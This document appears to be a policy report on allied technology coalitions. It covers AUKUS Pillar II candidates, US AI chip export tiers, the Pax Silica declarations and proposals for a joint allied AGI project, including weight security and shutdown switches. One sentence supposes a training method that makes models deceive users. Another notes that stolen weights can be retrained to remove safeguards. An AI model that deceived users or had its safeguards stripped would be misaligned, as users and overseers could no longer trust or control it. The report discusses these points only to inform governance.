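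New Zealand is the smallest of the four candidates and has the least industry to offer. Its advantages are its long record of sharing secrets with the founders and its knowledge of the South Pacific. But it depends heavily on trade with China, and RUSI's *Expanding AUKUS Pillar 2* (2024) describes it and South Korea as especially vulnerable to Chinese pressure over joining.

New Zealand held an election on 7 November 2026, and neither bloc could immediately claim victory. Coalition talks were still under way on 29 November, according to 1News' *New NZ First MP hedges on if BNZ buyback is a good* (2026). Luxon's government had moved closer to the United States and Australia. The opposition Labour Party promised to criticise both China and the United States "consistently", which would make it harder to join a military technology group led by Washington. The Lowy Institute's *New Zealand’s foreign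 policy could change* (2026) predicted that the result would affect the tone of foreign policy more than its general direction. New Zealand was unlikely to make a major commitment on AUKUS before it had a new government.

New Zealand has other ways to strengthen its defence ties. In July 2026 it was preparing for talks on joining a new alliance between Australia and Fiji, according to *New Zealand Eyes Pacific Defence Alliance With Fiji And Australia* (Tukaki, 2026). Joining would bring it closer to Australia without the domestic argument over AUKUS, but would be a poor substitute for access to American and British technology.

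### South Korea

South Korea has openly said it wants to join Pillar II. According to RUSI, the country hopes for a broader and stronger alliance with the United States as North Korea builds more missiles and nuclear weapons. On 1 May 2024, after talks between South Korean and Australian ministers in Melbourne, the two governments announced that South Korea might take part.

South Korea could probably contribute more manufacturing capacity than any other candidate. It already sells arms to Australia and has worked on hypersonic missiles. Its armed forces have a centre for military AI and have been developing AI surveillance systems and robots.

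South Korea's obstacles to joining are its secrecy laws, its trade with China and its domestic politics. Its parties disagree about how closely to align with Washington against Beijing. Broinowski warned in 2024 that South Korea's participation was not certain. By then, President Yoon Suk Yeol, who favoured closer ties with the United States and Japan, had already lost ground in parliamentary elections. He was out of office by mid-2025.

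By late 2026 South Korea's best chance of easier access to American military technology was the State Department's planned general licence, which was separate from AUKUS. But the licence would not let South Korean companies help design new AUKUS equipment.

### The American review and the first signature project

In 2025 the Pentagon reviewed whether AUKUS served American interests. While the partnership was in doubt, its founders were in a poor position to promise anything to a fourth country. President Trump then told officials to go "full steam ahead", and in May 2026 Hegseth said, without describing the review's findings, that it had only strengthened the partnership.

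On 30 May 2026, in Singapore, the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project". It will supply sensors, weapons and other payloads for underwater drones, with deliveries from 2027. The payloads are meant for tasks such as protecting seabed cables, finding submarines, clearing mines and striking targets. Britain promised more than £150 million, about one-fortieth of the £6 billion it is putting into building submarines during the current parliament.

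Nockels described two stages. In the first, each country will develop payloads separately for a different type of task and offer them for sale to the other two. Britain might make a sensor that detects damage to cables, and Australia might buy it and fit it to its own drones. To move quickly, Australia will choose from payloads it was already considering for its national programme, so the first deliveries may come more from existing national work than from joint development. In the second stage, the three countries plan to develop and produce payloads together.

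Even the founders may need licences to share some Pillar II technology, because the list of technologies excluded from the arms-export exemption includes classified payloads for underwater drones, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) reports that the ministers agreed to narrow the list, but they had not yet changed it when the law firm wrote.

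The agency's summary of the meeting mentions no new partners. Japan's absence is a little surprising, since the founders had chosen maritime drones as the first area for cooperation with it. The project could still make it easier for Japan to join later. If the three navies agree on common fittings, power supplies and software connections, a Japanese manufacturer could build a drone that carries their payloads without having helped to design them.

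### Whether to deliver before widening

Critics have long said that Pillar II produces too little. Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, conceded in Singapore that AUKUS had "talked too much and delivered too little" before the current governments took office. Nockels rejected the criticism and pointed to the classified work and the published trials.

Assessments later in the year treated the question as open. In September, Edel (2026) wrote in *AUKUS Turns Five* that the partnership had built a framework for deterrence and now had to prove that it worked. Shephard's *Five years on* noted in October that the governments had not said publicly what would follow the drone project. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) on 3 December, Bryce Barros argues that successful experiments do not by themselves put equipment in soldiers'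 hands. He would judge Pillar II by how well its products meet agreed military needs and how long it takes, once a need is identified, to field the first product that meets it.

By that standard, the founders had reason to be cautious about new partners. The Lowy Institute's earlier article called speculation about new members perhaps the most troubling sign that the governments were using announcements to appear to make progress. The founders also still have barriers to remove among themselves. Nockels said companies kept bringing up the differences between the three countries' cybersecurity requirements, and British and Australian ministers were still working on security clearances in early 2026.

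More partners would multiply such problems. Three countries form three pairs, and each pair needs rules for exchanging secrets and technology. Adding Japan would make six pairs, and adding all four candidates would make 21. But Japan already has agreements with each founder on protecting classified information, so adding it to one project would be much easier than one would expect from the number of pairs.

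The case for widening Pillar II is partly industrial and financial. The House of Commons Library's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Advanced Capabilities* (2024) reports that the Commons defence and foreign affairs committees both suggested bringing in the four candidates. GCAP shows how a new partner can help a programme when a founder is short of funds, but GCAP is developing a single, very expensive fighter that every partner needs. In the first stage of the drone project, each country pays for its own payloads, so a fourth member would give the others more products to buy without reducing what they spend on their own.

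RUSI wanted the founders to invite all four candidates together, though not to every project. It argued that if they confirmed only one, China could press the others to stay out, and opponents of closer ties with Washington would gain support in the countries left waiting. The Asia Society Policy Institute also favoured all four but accepted that they could join in stages. Pacific Forum preferred to start with Japan and use its entry to find problems in the process.

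Inviting Japan first looks more practical in late 2026 than inviting the four candidates together. A joint invitation would have to wait for a new government in New Zealand and better relations between Canada and the United States. It would also delay Japan's entry, even though Japan has already worked with the founders at sea. RUSI's concern about the countries left behind is reasonable, but more than two years of uncertainty have already put all four candidates under the same pressure.

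The best time to admit a partner also depends on what it would contribute. Japan's work on underwater communication is most useful now, before the founders settle their technical standards, because changing a signal format becomes expensive once several navies have bought equipment that uses it. South Korea's factories would be more useful after 2027, if the first payloads work and the three navies want them in large numbers.

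## Pax Silica and the US country tiers for AI chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted nearly every country into three tiers for buying AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew the plan that May, and in December it launched Pax Silica, a loose group of countries that supply chips, minerals, energy or money for AI. The two administrations favoured rather different countries. Five of the nine states that joined the United States in signing Pax Silica's latest declaration, in November 2026, had been in Biden's middle tier.

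### What each tier could buy

BIS called its 2025 rule the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Officials wanted to stop China from getting restricted chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and countries they trusted.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 18 favoured partners | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | A national cap, with larger amounts for approved companies |
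| Lower | China, Russia, Iran and most other countries under a US arms embargo | Licences normally refused |

The 18 favoured partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

BIS measured purchases by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. BIS capped each middle-tier country's purchases at a combined score of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 H100s, over the three years to the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by reaching an agreement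 with Washington on export controls and security.

Companies that met American security standards faced looser limits. An approved company based in the middle tier could have installed the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. Approved companies from the United States or a favoured country could build data centres across the middle tier, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the upper tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in India, and up to 250,000 across the middle tier.

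A company's nationality mattered as well as its location. A Chinese-owned data centre in Frankfurt would not have received Germany's treatment.

The rule also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training. These controls covered only the most advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

### Allies in the middle tier

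BIS said the 18 partners in the upper tier protected sensitive technology well and had technology industries that fitted American interests. An alliance with the United States was neither necessary nor sufficient for a place in that tier. BIS included Ireland, which is neutral but hosts many American companies' data centres. It put Poland and Portugal in the middle tier, although both belong to NATO. South Korea and Taiwan were in the upper tier, although a month earlier BIS had left them off its list of countries exempt from controls on chipmaking equipment.

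Seventeen of the 27 EU countries were outside the upper tier. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The EU also worried that separate rules for its members would disrupt its single market, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) ("US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration, EU prepares to follow"). Goods normally move freely between Germany and Poland, but Germany would have had to stop some chips at the border to comply with the American caps. Poland had particular reason to feel slighted because it was spending a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member.

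American companies objected too. In February 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that customers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. Smith was warning about backfill, but China had few AI chips to offer at the time. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. The risk of backfill would have grown as Chinese production increased.

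The offence to allies was more immediate. Few of the smaller European countries were likely to need 50,000 H100s by 2027, so the caps would hardly have affected them. But by publishing a list, BIS told each of their governments that Washington trusted it less than its neighbours.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. That week, while touring the Gulf, President Trump announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November his administration authorised two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Either purchase would have exceeded the basic cap the rule had set for a whole country over three years. Washington was now deciding how many chips a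 country could have by negotiating with each one separately instead of applying a public formula.

### How many countries signed first

Pax Silica began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, led by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. Accounts of its founding members differ because some count the countries at the summit and others count those that signed its declaration. The State Department had invited eight partners: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The Netherlands and the UAE attended but did not sign. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists the other six and the United States as the seven original signatories. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, took part as guests.

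Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026 and India in February. Finland and Sweden had also joined by June, when Helberg held a second summit. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cited a Financial Times report that Helberg expected Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama to join that week, which would bring the total to 24 countries. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands announced their participation at the June summit.

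ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. The extra one may be the EU, which is not a country. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

A much larger group of 35 signed a different document, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026. ITIF says the statement is about expanding access to AI, encouraging its use and strengthening digital infrastructure. Helberg presented it as a commitment to policies that favour growth over restrictions, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). A government could support this aim without joining an effort to move supply chains away from China, so signing the statement is not evidence that it belongs to Pax Silica.

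### What signing brings and requires

Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* aim to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted data centres and networks, and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. They also intend to respond to unfair trade practices, but only through "complementary actions as appropriate", so each government can decide not to act. According to Tao, the Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding.

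The benefits are nearly as vague. The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across all levels of AI technology, from minerals to advanced models. The declaration does not give any country an export licence or a guaranteed supply of chips. The UAE did gain better access to American exports in 2026, but through a BIS rule that Washington could have issued even if the UAE had not signed.

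In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped to attract private and sovereign-wealth investors. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million is small for an industry where one advanced chip plant can cost $20 billion.

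A second project would start in Panama, where the State Department has offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system it calls the Silicon Highway. The system would compare shipping records with customs declarations, use AI to flag risky cargo and let trusted shipments through faster. Such checks could make it harder to smuggle chips through a busy port. Applications closed in August, but Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm an award by 17 November. In June, Helberg also announced Pax Pass, a platform to help valuable AI goods move between partners.

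The declaration contains no admission test, voting rule or procedure for expulsion. In practice the United States invites countries and organises the summits, which makes entry much easier than under a consensus rule. Israel signed in December 2025 and Qatar in January 2026, although the two have no diplomatic relations and Israel had bombed a meeting of Hamas officials in Doha that September. If Israel had held a veto like the one Turkey reportedly uses against Cyprus at Wassenaar, Qatar's entry might have been much harder.

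Taiwan's position was more awkward because few signatories recognise it as a state. In January 2026 the offices that unofficially represent Washington and Taipei signed a separate joint statement supporting the declaration's principles. Taiwan therefore cooperates with the United States on Pax Silica without other governments having to sign alongside it. Unlike Chip 4, the arrangement does not need South Korea or Japan to take part.

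Canada has no such diplomatic obstacle. It was a guest in December 2025, but ITIF does not list it among the first signatories, and it was not among the countries Helberg named in June.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. They were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE.

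The department said the new declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", in a statement carried by Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The baseline consists of two broad categories that the signatories agree to protect:

- sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage;
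- critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks, communications and digital platforms, whose disruption or hostile control could cause serious harm.

The first category is very wide. A machine for printing the most advanced chips clearly belongs in it, but an ordinary industrial chemical might too, if only two or three companies make it and a hostile state could gain leverage by buying those companies. Export-control lists usually avoid this uncertainty by setting technical thresholds, such as the 34-qubit threshold in the matching national controls on quantum computers. The San Francisco Declaration has no common control list, and its signatories did not create binding export restrictions.

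The signatories proposed five working groups on policies that encourage innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure supply chain hubs, and the security of the technology itself. The State Department calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI.

A central aim is to prevent unauthorised transfers. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) emphasises leaks of technical knowledge, while Combs' *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) also mentions misuse. For now, each signatory will rely on its own laws, which it has promised to enforce more strongly.

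Those laws do not always cover what Washington wants to stop. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused them of misleading suppliers about where the servers would end up. Singapore had no general duty to enforce American export controls, so if the men had told the suppliers the truth, they might not have broken its law. A working group could help by warning governments about suspicious buyers, but Singapore would need to change its rules to close the gap.

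### Why the Europeans did not sign in San Francisco

The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had signed the first declaration and were expected to sign the second within days. EU countries did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November and had not finished coordinating their positions by the 15th, according to 凤凰网. None of the four appears to have signed by early December. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine others on 25 November.

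Some EU governments found the definitions too vague and wanted objective criteria. They feared that Washington would decide what counted as sensitive and then press them to restrict it. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) also describes concern about the EU's freedom to regulate. The American government has long criticised European rules on AI, and a working group on "pro-innovation" policy could give it another place to do so.

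The name of the technology was also disputed. The EU's AI Act defines artificial intelligence but not superintelligence, so the Commission wanted a note explaining that it understood the two as the same. The final text settled the wording with a footnote to this effect for "some participants", but the argument over definitions remained unresolved.

France had been more hostile from the start. Tao cites a Euronews report that French critics called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe".

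The MATCH Act may have added to the delay, although no public account confirms this. The Netherlands, Germany and Sweden all oppose the bill. The Dutch government would find it awkward to promise closer cooperation on sensitive technology while Congress was threatening to take over its decisions about ASML.

### Alliance, democracy, capital or supply

The nine partners that signed in San Francisco have little in common politically:

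| Partner | Mutual-defence treaty with the US | Tier in the 2025 chip rule | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Upper | Lithium and rare earths |
| Britain | Yes | Upper | Chip design and AI research |
| Japan | Yes | Upper | Chipmaking equipment and materials |
| South Korea | Yes | Upper | Memory chips |
| India | No | Middle | Engineers and a very large market |
| Israel | No | Middle | Chip design and cybersecurity |
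| Qatar | No | Middle | Capital, gas and helium |
| Singapore | No | Middle | Chip plants and shipping |
| UAE | No | Middle | Capital, energy and data centres |

Countries clearly did not need to be US allies to join, since only four of the nine have a defence treaty with the United States. Kazakhstan even belongs to a military alliance led by Russia, but it has uranium and many of the minerals that the coalition wants.

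Democracy does not explain the membership either. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies whose rulers do not face elections, and one party has governed Singapore since 1959. The first declaration refers to "reliable" and "trusted" partners but does not mention democracy.

Capital helps explain why the two Gulf states were admitted. Both have large sovereign wealth funds, and the State Department wants such funds to invest alongside it. They also have cheap energy for data centres, and Qatar is a major producer of helium, which chip plants use for cooling. Capital is a less convincing reason for admitting Argentina, Chile or Panama. Argentina and Chile have lithium, and Panama has the canal.

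A useful place in the supply chain best explains the membership as a whole. But the State Department counts minerals, energy, logistics, finance and software as parts of that chain, so almost any country could qualify. Supply-chain importance also doesn't explain why the Netherlands and Taiwan, perhaps the two most important suppliers after the United States, were missing from the San Francisco list. The Dutch had not yet agreed to sign, and Taiwan's diplomatic status was an obstacle. Membership therefore also depends on whether a government is willing and politically able to sign.

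The Biden administration's tiers were meant to identify safe customers for finished chips, so BIS worried about smuggling and about who would control large data centres. For Pax Silica, Helberg was looking for suppliers and investors. The UAE looked risky as a customer but valuable as an investor, which is partly why its standing changed so much between the two lists.

### Too loose, too broad and too exclusive

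One criticism of Pax Silica is that it does not require signatories to stop selling anything to China, buy more from their partners or contribute to the fund. If Australia opens a rare-earth refinery and China then cuts its prices, the other signatories have not promised to keep buying Australian rare earths. The declarations mention this kind of problem but offer no guaranteed purchases or minimum price. Governments could still agree on such measures separately, and a common forum may make that easier.

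Another is that the group tries to do too much. Its projects range from port security to a training programme with Stanford University. CoCom met weekly to discuss particular sales, so members could see what they had achieved. Pax Silica's working groups will need similarly specific tasks, such as finding a second source for one mineral, before anyone can judge them. The Senate's appropriations committee has asked the State Department for a strategy covering the initiative, but Bureaucracy Times notes that the request appears in an explanatory statement, not an enacted law.

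The absence of Canada and Mexico is harder to defend, since it makes little economic sense if the aim is a dependable supply chain. Canada mines or refines several minerals that the coalition needs, and Mexican factories assemble many of the AI servers that American companies buy. Both countries are closer and better connected to the United States than most of the signatories. Washington's trade disputes with both are a likely reason for leaving them out. Private companies will keep buying from them anyway, so the practical harm comes from losing the two governments' help with export enforcement, investment screening and plans for shortages.

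After the San Francisco signing, China's foreign ministry objected that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, added that excluding China would raise costs and deprive the signatories' companies of customers.

The State Department has described Pax Silica since its launch as a partnership that benefits its members and is not meant to isolate anyone. Neither declaration names China, but the signatories' complaints about overcapacity, dumping and economic coercion are the ones Western governments usually make about Beijing, and one of the initiative's main purposes is to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals. The claim that it is not meant to isolate anyone is therefore hard to take at face value. China's charge that the group is ideological is also unconvincing,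 given how many kinds of government belong to it.

The weak commitments are an advantage for countries that trade heavily with China. South Korea and Singapore could sign both declarations without promising to stop selling China any particular product, which gives Beijing less reason to punish them.

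## Proposals for an allied AI project and whom they would admit

Pax Silica's members have agreed to cooperate on the supplies that AI needs, but not to build AI together. Several researchers and the head of one leading AI company want allied states to go further, though none of their plans has been carried out. Some propose a joint project to develop the most advanced models. Others would leave development to companies and have governments agree on safety rules and who may buy AI chips.

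The idea predates Pax Silica. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do.) In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a coalition of democracies that would build superintelligence and share its benefits with countries that agreed not to build their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a similar "entente" that year.

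In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) gave the clearest early test for membership. A state would join by committing to regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and help keep dangerous AI out of non-members' hands. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and software. O'Keefe expected the United States and its democratic allies to form the core, but left open whether other kinds of government could join.

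### The satellite precedent

The most detailed recent plan, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to the paper, the United States could have built the network alone in the 1960s, but chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a system that neglected poor countries.

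Washington negotiated first with a small group made up of the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on each country's expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1%, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good.

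The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

### Forethought's plan for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, which already share secrets, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. It leaves out Taiwan, the main producer of advanced AI chips, to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan and China could both apply as non-founding members.

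The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would not get votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The plan's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight allies, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Without that condition, the United States could make every major decision alone if companies bought all the shares on sale and the reserved 10% carried no votes, because it would then hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78%.

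Entry would be fairly easy, because rejecting an applicant willing to pay and follow the rules would count as a major decision. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, one objection is enough to keep a country out.

Countries that stayed outside could still buy access to models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. In return, they could not attack members or train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations without permission. That is about 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Forethought published the plan as unfinished work, and its author does not currently intend to develop it further.

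### Other recent proposals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. The candidates include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington would consult them but make the decisions itself, because it would be unlikely to accept a system in which others could outvote or block it. The allies could bargain before joining and leave if they were unhappy. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution affected how much technology it received and how soon.

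Two other proposals exclude the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and computing facilities but too few resources to keep up alone. It does not name the members or set a voting rule, and it leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, release them openly or run them centrally.

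*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes that the EU, Canada and Australia start the project, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full votes. Members would commit most of their money and facilities irrevocably and in advance, because Leicht expects Washington to try to buy some members off.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, describes a looser coalition that would start with democracies and gradually admit other states that met its standards. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, deny them to adversaries, help defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a state met the standards. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the plan because it competes with the Chinese developers that would lose access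 to chips.

| Plan | Founders or entry test | Who decides | What outsiders get | What outsiders give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Three commitments | Not specified | No access to controlled chips and models | Nothing unless they join |
| US-led partnership | US, democratic allies and companies | US government | Not settled | Not settled |
| Bridge-power partnership | Countries not named | Not specified | Possible research partnerships | Not specified |
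| Intelsat for AGI | Five Eyes and four chip suppliers | Governments, by shareholding | Use of models, trade and some profits | Limits on training; no attacks |
| Middle-power project | EU, Canada and Australia | Members; voting rule not specified | Guaranteed access | Money |
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies, then others that meet its standards | Not specified | No share of the chip supply | Nothing unless they join |

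Canada and Australia appear in every plan that names its members. Taiwan is a proposed founder only in Belfield's.

### What an AI coalition could share

A coalition could share at least seven things, and its members could take some of them back much more easily than others.

| What members share | Can the supplier take it back? | How many holders it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Very few |
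| Training methods | No | Few |
| Computing power | Yes for remote access; hard for exported chips | Many for remote access, fewer for chips |
| Safety findings | No, but there is rarely a reason to | Many, unless they help attackers |
| Incident reports | No | Many for summaries, few for details of unfixed flaws |
| Use of finished models | Yes, for future use | Very many |
| Revenue | Future payments only | Any number, with smaller shares |

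If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it, run the model without telling the supplier, and retrain it to remove safeguards.

Belfield considers sending a model's weights to licensed organisations in each member country, which could adapt the model to local needs, much as an enrichment plant ships uranium to power stations under inspection. Inspectors can notice missing uranium by weighing the stock, but they couldn't detect a copied file the same way, because the original would still be there.

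Researchers take their knowledge of training methods with them when they change jobs. Leicht suggests that a middle-power project should rely on hiring researchers from rival laboratories, and calls this a partly legal form of industrial espionage. Learning methods this way may become harder as companies let fewer employees see each part of the work.

A supplier can stop remote access to its computers at any time, but it cannot easily recover exported chips. O'Keefe worries that a country could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. One possible remedy is a chip that slows down or stops working unless the supplier keeps renewing its permission, but engineers still have to develop a secure and affordable version.

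Access to finished models is the easiest benefit to withdraw, which makes sharing it safe for the supplier but unreliable for everyone else. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Leicht attributes the order to domestic worries about cybersecurity and thinks Washington hardly considered its allies. Users who lose access keep the answers they have already received, which they can use to train a weaker imitation of the model.

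Safety findings usually become more useful as more developers know about them. If one company discovers that a training method makes models deceive their users, its partners can avoid the method without learning how to build the company's models. A report on how someone bypassed a safeguard needs more care, because it also helps attackers until developers fix the problem.

### Protecting weights from theft by states

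The best public evidence on weight security is not reassuring, and some of it is old. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for AI weights. Belfield reported that September that no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A developer would need the fourth or fifth to withstand a determined state. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4, but did not design them to stop the most capable state attackers. No developer is publicly known to have reached the higher levels since.

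Meeting strict security standards would change how AI companies work. Staff might have to work in windowless secure rooms, leave their phones outside, and let investigators look into their finances and foreign relatives. Many government sites also admit only citizens, which would be a particular problem for a project meant to bring together researchers from several countries.

Belfield would put the computers in the United States and have American security agencies protect them. This avoids relying on the weakest member's security, but it leaves the allies without physical control of anything. Keeping allies out altogether would not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project, was a British citizen, but several other spies on the project were American.

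Forethought proposes to encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders one part, so that at least six would have to agree to unlock them. If each founder held a complete copy instead, a 2% annual risk of a leak in each country would mean a 17% annual risk for the group. Splitting the file would protect it from theft in a single country and from an American attempt to take sole control.

The protection is weaker once the model is in use, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run it. A spy with enough access to a working data centre might copy them. The US government might also do so, since half of the project's computing power would be on American territory. Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding member a switch to shut down the data centres. This could stop a member from using the project's machines, but would not recover stolen weights.

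### Racing with China

An obvious objection to a closed club is that it would push China to move faster. China is already close enough to compete. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats China and the United States as the only places where companies develop frontier models.

Belfield replies that a joint project would alarm China less than a purely American one, because several governments would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret and the project could show Beijing some of its safety tests. This is plausible, but China might also fear a project more if it combined American, Dutch and Japanese resources.

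Forethought's proposal would let China join the project or stay outside and share in the profits. Either way, China would need permission for large training runs from a body in which the United States held most of the votes, and it is hard to see why China would agree. The satellite precedent gives little reason to expect a Chinese rival to stay small. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, did stay small, but most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the country had little need for an international system. China has much stronger reasons to want its own AI.

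*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances. This deals with the race directly, but the two rivals would have to let each other check where their AI chips are.

### Slow decisions and unequal votes

A larger group could leak more information and find it harder to make decisions. Forethought suggests giving a few founding members full access to the technology and later members only limited access. Under its proposal, the United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions.

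Even this could take a while. Intelsat had few founders and the United States was in a hurry, but they still needed two years to reach their interim agreement, which would be a long time in AI.

The allies might also refuse to pay for a project they could not steer. Under Forethought's plan, Germany and Japan would each give up the right to train the largest models independently in exchange for an average of less than 2% of the shares. They might still accept, since neither has a frontier developer to lose and they might otherwise have no influence.

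### The companies that own the models

Private companies own the leading models, so governments would have to gain access to them before they could share them. Belfield estimates that buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and expects them to fight any seizure in court. The partnership would instead let companies profit from joining, and would pressure those that stayed out by buying the newest chips first. Forethought's proposed project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for larger training runs than they could otherwise afford.

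The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests spreading ownership of a private AGI company. Anyone could buy one class of shares, while only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy others. Foreign governments could also invest, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. This would not require a new international organisation, but shareholders would still be exposed to decisions by the company's home government. The order to Anthropic shows that Washington doesn't need to own an AI company to decide which foreigners use its models.

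### Allies that build their own

Allies left out of an American project could start their own, but the cost is daunting. Leicht estimates it at roughly $500 billion over four years. Brookings reports that five American technology companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it in AI.

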